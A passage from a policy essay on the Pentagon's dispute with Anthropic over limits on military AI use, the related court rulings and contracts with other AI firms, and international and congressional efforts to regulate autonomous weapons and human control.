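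Katsas's fear therefore isn't absurd, but it applies to every supplier, since any of them could train a model to refuse something. The Pentagon had singled out the one that announced its limits in advance, although a company that wanted to sabotage the military would probably have signed the contract without disclosing any limits.

The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. The San Francisco ruling removed the much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Neither court decided who should set limits on military AI. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, and nobody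 has ordered Anthropic to sell. Using the Defense Production Act would have directly raised the question of who sets the limits, but Hegseth didn't use it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

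Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. On 1 May it announced AI deals with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026)). Vincent later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

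Other parts of the government chose to use Anthropic's technology. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Officials could argue that using a model to find software flaws involves neither of the two disputed uses. That defense makes sense if the dispute was only over terms, but it doesn't explain why officials would allow a suspected saboteur's model near the country's most sensitive networks.

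### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and in September 2026 published the more than 400 heavily redacted pages it had obtained. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and join its tabletop exercises.

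They also promised "risk forecasting" to help the department understand the dangers of future models and avoid surprises. The Pentagon had paid Anthropic to warn it about risks a few months before the company warned that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can ask a supplier for forecasts without letting it make the decisions, but the forecasts are much less useful if the supplier can expect to be punished for unwelcome ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the arrangement itself, and told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products.

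The terms diverged in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted the models on classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly agreed, and Anthropic did not.

| Company | What the published documents contain | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The 2025 agreement and an amendment of 27 February 2026 for classified networks, which sends company engineers to work with military commands | All of a section headed "System Oversight" |
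| Google | The 2025 agreement, including seminars on "responsible AI", and later amendments | The agreement for classified networks |
| xAI | The 2025 agreement and later amendments | The agreement for classified networks |
| Anthropic | The 2025 agreement and later amendments | Redacted parts; it signed no agreement for classified networks without its two limits |

Only OpenAI's papers have an oversight section. This may be because OpenAI negotiated more than its rivals did, but The Intercept was still waiting for the Google and xAI documents where such a section would appear, so those companies may have one too.

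OpenAI claims much the same limits as Anthropic. Its spokesman said that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". In early March the company published new wording on domestic surveillance, after critics attacked the first version (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026)). Yet the contract allows "all lawful purposes". Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the company reconciles this permission with its limits by basing its guardrails on existing law and Pentagon policy.

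If the limits work that way, they can change with Pentagon policy. For example, if the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons permits something that the 2023 version made difficult, a limit tied to Pentagon policy would loosen too, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone and wrote that the message did not reflect his considered views. Outsiders can't settle the matter while the key passages are redacted.

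One version of OpenAI's contract called for "Mission Models" that were made for national security and had "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed to its reporters that the document was the signed contract, then within hours told them to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The signed amendment has a section with the same heading, but the text is redacted.

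The Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal", and OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the company agreed to provide one. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean something more modest, since an army has good reasons to want a model that will discuss explosives with its engineers. The phrase could describe a model that answers lawful questions or one that answers everything.

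### The government's case and the maker's

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. This matters even if Anthropic is trustworthy, because another supplier could have the opposite values and sell its software only for use under looser rules on civilian casualties. If one company may restrain an elected government for reasons of conscience, it isn't obvious why another shouldn't be allowed to pressure the government out of ambition. Khlaaf, who wants far stricter rules for military AI, also finds it worrying that private companies make decisions about warfare that belong to states.

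Michael said in court papers that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with 83 seconds before a missile arrives can't wait for the company to answer. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the San Francisco ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

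But Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The democratic argument is that elected officials should decide what the military does, which doesn't mean that any particular company must help. The Pentagon found other suppliers within hours. The word "lawful" also settles less than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, often in secret, and Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers.

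Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. Nobody accuses a helicopter manufacturer of seizing a veto over military operations when it sets a maximum load. The Pentagon's 2020 principles required "well-defined uses" for the same reason. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests they found this argument persuasive or at least thought the punishment excessive. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support of Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

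The argument that developers should set limits because they know how their models fail works well for autonomous weapons, where Amodei objected mainly that Claude isn't reliable enough yet. It works less well for mass surveillance, because most people who oppose using a model to track millions of Americans would oppose it more if the model worked perfectly. Anthropic openly acknowledged that its objection to surveillance rested mainly on its values. A company is entitled to refuse work on grounds of conscience, but knowing how a model fails doesn't make its engineers better judges of how much privacy Americans should have.

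The weapons dispute could probably have ended in a compromise modeled on MIL-STD-882. Anthropic would have stated how often Claude makes mistakes and in which conditions, and a senior official would have had to sign for the risk of using it outside those conditions. Chauncey Starr thought the work should be divided this way, with the maker measuring the risk and the government accepting or rejecting it. Anthropic might still have refused to take part, but the Pentagon would have had a record of who knew what. No similar measurement would resolve the dispute over surveillance.

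Alex Karp of Palantir sides with the government because of his view of deterrence. If safety depends on adversaries believing that America can and will strike, then a supplier that might withhold its software weakens the threat. Karp and Zamiska compare software to rifles. They think that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it and continue to debate separately whether to send the Marine abroad. The comparison is appealing, and it lets voters join the argument over the use of force. However, it fits least well for the two uses Anthropic refused, because a rifle doesn't choose its target or read anyone's messages.

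### What Congress has and hasn't decided

A third answer is that Congress should set these limits, rather than Hegseth or Amodei. A statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and it would stay in force when secretaries and chief executives change. It would also fit the "any lawful use" rule. Any use that Congress forbade would be unlawful, so the limits would not depend on companies refusing requests.

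So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. No federal law requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Surveillance law has large gaps of the kind Amodei described, since agencies can buy a lot of data about Americans that they would need a warrant to demand.

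Congress's chance to change this in 2026 was the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon before the bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, sent to the full Senate on 16 June, included rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate committee released what it called negotiated text (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

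The House released a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two texts still differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. It also includes an intelligence authorisation act. The Senate's intelligence committee proposed labels for AI-assisted targeting intelligence in a bill of the same kind. None of these provisions binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

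A law against a particular act, such as compiling files on millions of Americans without a warrant, would apply to whichever AI model came next, which answers the usual objection that Congress is too slow to regulate AI. The objection does apply to a law about a particular model, which would be out of date before it passed. The bill took 175 days to get from the Senate committee to the December text, and at Hegseth's pace the Pentagon could have replaced its models five times in that period.

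## How international rules and civilian AI bodies use the word

Like Congress, other legislatures have left the limits on military AI unsettled. Some have passed detailed laws on AI, but the main ones do not cover the armed forces.

### Civilian laws that leave out defence

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some uses of AI and requires risk management, accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used only for defence or national security, whether by ministries or private contractors. Two other civilian regimes have similar gaps.

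| Regime | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems that also have civilian uses, and military systems that someone puts to civilian use |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | "Matters relating to national defence" | Most other government uses of AI, with an optional exemption for national security |
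| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (2025) | Anything outside the "non-military domain" | Research summaries and diplomatic discussion of civilian AI |

Because of the word "exclusively", the EU law still covers some software that armies use. If an army lends its face-recognition system to the police, the Act applies to what the police do with it. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must also follow the Act's rules for such models, even if an army is one of its customers. Soldiers may therefore benefit from some civilian safety work, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the model is fit to pick targets.

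The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes defence entirely. It also lets governments exempt national security work, which includes much of what intelligence agencies do, on the understanding that they still respect international law and democratic institutions.

The EU bases its exemption on its treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on public international law, which an explanatory passage in the Act calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. But international law has no specific rules for AI weapons yet, although governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. Under the exemption, a European regulator can fine the maker of a carelessly built recruitment tool but not an army whose targeting software has the same fault.

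### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

AI safety institutes, government laboratories that test advanced models, did a lot to make "AI safety" a public standard. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and the US soon followed, but both institutes had been renamed by June 2025. Neither can order a company, let alone an army, to withdraw a model.

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and that he had come to talk about opportunity. He also said that concerns about safety wouldn't all "go out the window". The US and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

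Three days later, Britain renamed its laboratory the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. On 3 June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and told the centre to test both American and foreign models and to resist burdensome foreign rules.

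Both name changes could mean a narrower mission or the same work under another name. Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, said the British institute's work "won't change", and there is good evidence for that. It had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which is very close to what developers mean by "AI safety". The American institute had also set up a task force on national security risks, with members from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, months before its name changed.

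The case for a narrower mission is stronger in Washington. In September 2025 the renamed centre reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The old institute could easily have run that test. But the centre also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which concerns competition between the two countries more than accidents.

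Britain's institute probably kept most of its work, while the US institute kept many of its tests but changed their purpose. Both governments gave less priority to bias, which matters to harm prevention in war because it can affect whom a system flags or targets. The institutes also moved closer to defence ministries without gaining any authority over them. They mostly study how an enemy or a criminal might misuse AI, and leave a government's own weapons to its own testers.

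### What the military texts promise

Governments have written separate texts for military AI, and their wording tends to depend on who took part in drafting them. Allies who expect to fight together mostly use engineering terms. NATO adopted six principles in 2021, and the US launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It applies ethical principles from the 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

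Wider gatherings talk more about human control. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. That same year, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The US and China both endorsed the first summit's call to use military AI in ways that do not "undermine international security, stability and accountability".

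| Text | Operative phrase | Main sense | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | Testing of "safety, security, and robustness" | Reliability | All members |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | "appropriate and rigorous testing within their well-defined uses" | Reliability | 58 states by late 2024, including the US and Britain but not China or Russia |
| British principles behind JSP 936 | "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Reliability | Policy of one ministry |
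| First General Assembly resolution (2023) | "challenges and concerns raised by autonomous weapons systems" | Harm prevention and human control | 152 for; Belarus, India, Mali and Russia against; 11 abstentions, including China |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul (2024) | "appropriate human involvement" | Human control | More than 60 states, including the US; China abstained |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, Spain (2026) | Humans remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons (a paraphrase) | Human control | 35 of 85 states; the US and China declined |
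| Geneva expert report (September 2026) | "control and human judgment" | Human control | Consensus |

None of these phrases refers to deterrence, not even NATO's, although deterring attacks is much of NATO's purpose. The governments may see deterrence as the reason to have the weapons and "safety" as a condition on using them. None of these texts defines safety as Alex Karp does, as having a scared adversary.

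Support for the REAIM texts fell between the second and third summits, according to figures in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The host had postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The CIGI paper explains that the third agreement tried to put the ideas of the first two into practice. States may be more willing to sign a general call than a list of things to do. But the US government had also changed between the two summits, so the extra detail may not explain the drop.

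The same change happened at the UN General Assembly. The US voted for the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the next one in committee, where it passed by 156 to 5. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts 163 supporters in 2026. Most governments support the resolutions, but they aren't binding.

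The Political Declaration had already lost content between its first version, in February 2023, and its November version. The first asked states to keep humans in control of the actions critical to using nuclear weapons, and referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version dropped both and kept only "appropriate care" by the people involved. More countries signed it, though nobody can say how many did so because of the deletions.

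### China and Russia in their own words

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition is so narrow that the ban would cover very little. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of "unacceptable" weapons: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that can exceed what people expect. A weapon apparently needs all five to count, so the ban wouldn't cover a drone with a working off switch, and few generals would want a weapon they could never stop.

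The same paper accepts highly autonomous weapons that are "always under human control", which it says people can use in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend at any time. This combines reliability with human control. ("Secure" raises the usual problem of translating *anquan*.) A Chinese position paper from 2021 also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Karp openly wants that kind of advantage for America. But China's own army is buying AI quickly, and China loses nothing by asking a stronger rival to give up its lead.

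Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers AI weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the Russian delegate calling human control an important way to ensure that such weapons comply with the law, but saying that states should decide for themselves what forms it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, the same claim American supporters make for accurate targeting.

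### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this mandate "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft.

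In the early hours of 5 September 2026, the experts agreed on a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon, after years of failing to settle on a definition. As in the Pentagon's directive, the test is what a system can do without human intervention, regardless of what its designers intended. In den Bosch also put on record that a commander can choose a particular formation as the target without making the weapon autonomous, but that a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is autonomous. That seems to answer part of the question about a swarm sent after tanks that then scatter, since drones that searched for other tanks would be choosing within a class.

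Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other provisions deleted at the end of the talks, including ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text intensively in the last 15 hours. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article by China's state news agency on the same report, adds that each country brought about ten lawyers and that the deletions included a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The agency has an interest in this story, but Human Rights Watch's list agrees with most of it.

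The US helped to remove "reliability" and "traceability", which is odd because the Pentagon adopted both as principles in 2020 and NATO did so a year later. The US may be willing to use these words when its own officials define them, but less so when a foreign court or a UN body might. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who said that Washington's position had hardened over six months towards guidelines instead of a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view.

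United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt partly with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

In November the treaty's parties met to decide what to do with the report. By then, according to Stop Killer Robots, 70 of them, a majority, had supported negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold campaigns for a treaty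 and is plainly disappointed, but he isn't the only one to describe the outcome this way.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST blames the US, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises Russia's opposition. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

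Consensus makes this kind of retreat hard to avoid. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

If softer wording raised each state's chance of agreeing to 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them agree would rise to 88 percent. Real governments follow their allies, and many have no strong view, so the true figures surely differ. But a chair who needs every state to agree has a strong reason to replace a clear word with one that no state objects to.

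### What "control and human judgment" requires

In December 2025, the experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", its main phrase on human control. The version that everybody accepted nine months later has "control and human judgment" instead.

The order matters because "human" could describe both nouns in the first version but only "judgment" in the second. A program that keeps a drone inside a set area is a form of control that no human has to exercise. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both words. States did not, but Human Rights Watch's summary a few days later welcomed the report for affirming "human control and judgment".

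Governments also read the phrase differently. Most of the statements below come from the preparatory meeting a week after the experts agreed, but Turkey's comes from the United Nations transcript of a session a few hours before they agreed.

| State | How it understood the phrase or the need for control |
|---|---|
| Turkey | Creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control |
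| Russia | Human control matters, but each state chooses its form |
| Italy | People can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly |
| France | The report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control |
| Panama | The report lacks guidance on applying judgment and control in practice |

Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy over a large area for two hours, and nobody watches it after launch. Turkey and Italy could call this compliant, because a person chose the area and the type of target. Austria might well object that no human is in control for most of those two hours. Both sides could cite the same three or four words, and nothing in the text would settle who was right. The chair of a consultation in May 2025 raised a similar question, asking whether an earlier version allowed indirect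 control, exercised before the system selects a target (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

The December draft would have narrowed the disagreement because it attached a list of measures to the phrase, and a lawyer can determine whether the drone meets each one. Users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They would be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission without a person.

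Some measures survived in the final report. It specifies how people exercise control and judgment, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting, and the US praised those paragraphs. But France listed limits on a system changing its own mission among the missing elements. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last evening, so that clause may have been dropped within hours of the end.

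There are reasonable arguments for vague wording. The rule of proportionality already depends on the vague word "excessive", and few people would be better off without the rule. Britain praised the report's "careful language" and expected lawyers and engineers to work out the principles elsewhere. A shared phrase also keeps the US, Russia and China in the same talks, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons that worry people most.

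However, "excessive" has acquired some meaning because courts, military manuals and investigators have applied it to real attacks for decades. No one is responsible for applying "control and human judgment" to a particular drone, and Turkey has formally said that the phrase adds nothing to existing law. States can accept the phrase while still disagreeing about the radar-hunting drone. The phrase has been more useful in keeping the talks going, since states that couldn't agree on a treaty have agreed to write a text of some kind by 2028.

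### Britain's proposal for 2027

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He fears a tipping point after which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

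Burnham uses "control" more broadly than the Geneva delegates do. He is worried about people losing control of the technology as a whole, while the delegates are arguing about who decides on a particular strike. A country could require a person to approve every drone attack and still let an AI system design its successor unsupervised, or it could supervise the design work and let drones attack without approval.

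The G20, like the Geneva talks, works by consensus, and it includes the US, Russia, India and Turkey, all of which preferred guidelines to a treaty in Geneva. Britain's record is mixed. It has promised, with the US and France, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and it signed the REAIM agreement in 2026. But it did not join the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that the Geneva draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

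Burnham will probably find it easy to get governments to endorse human control in principle, since even Russia endorses it. He could learn more by asking each government, before anyone signs, whether the compact covers its armed forces and whether a drone that hunts radars on its own for two hours would violate it.
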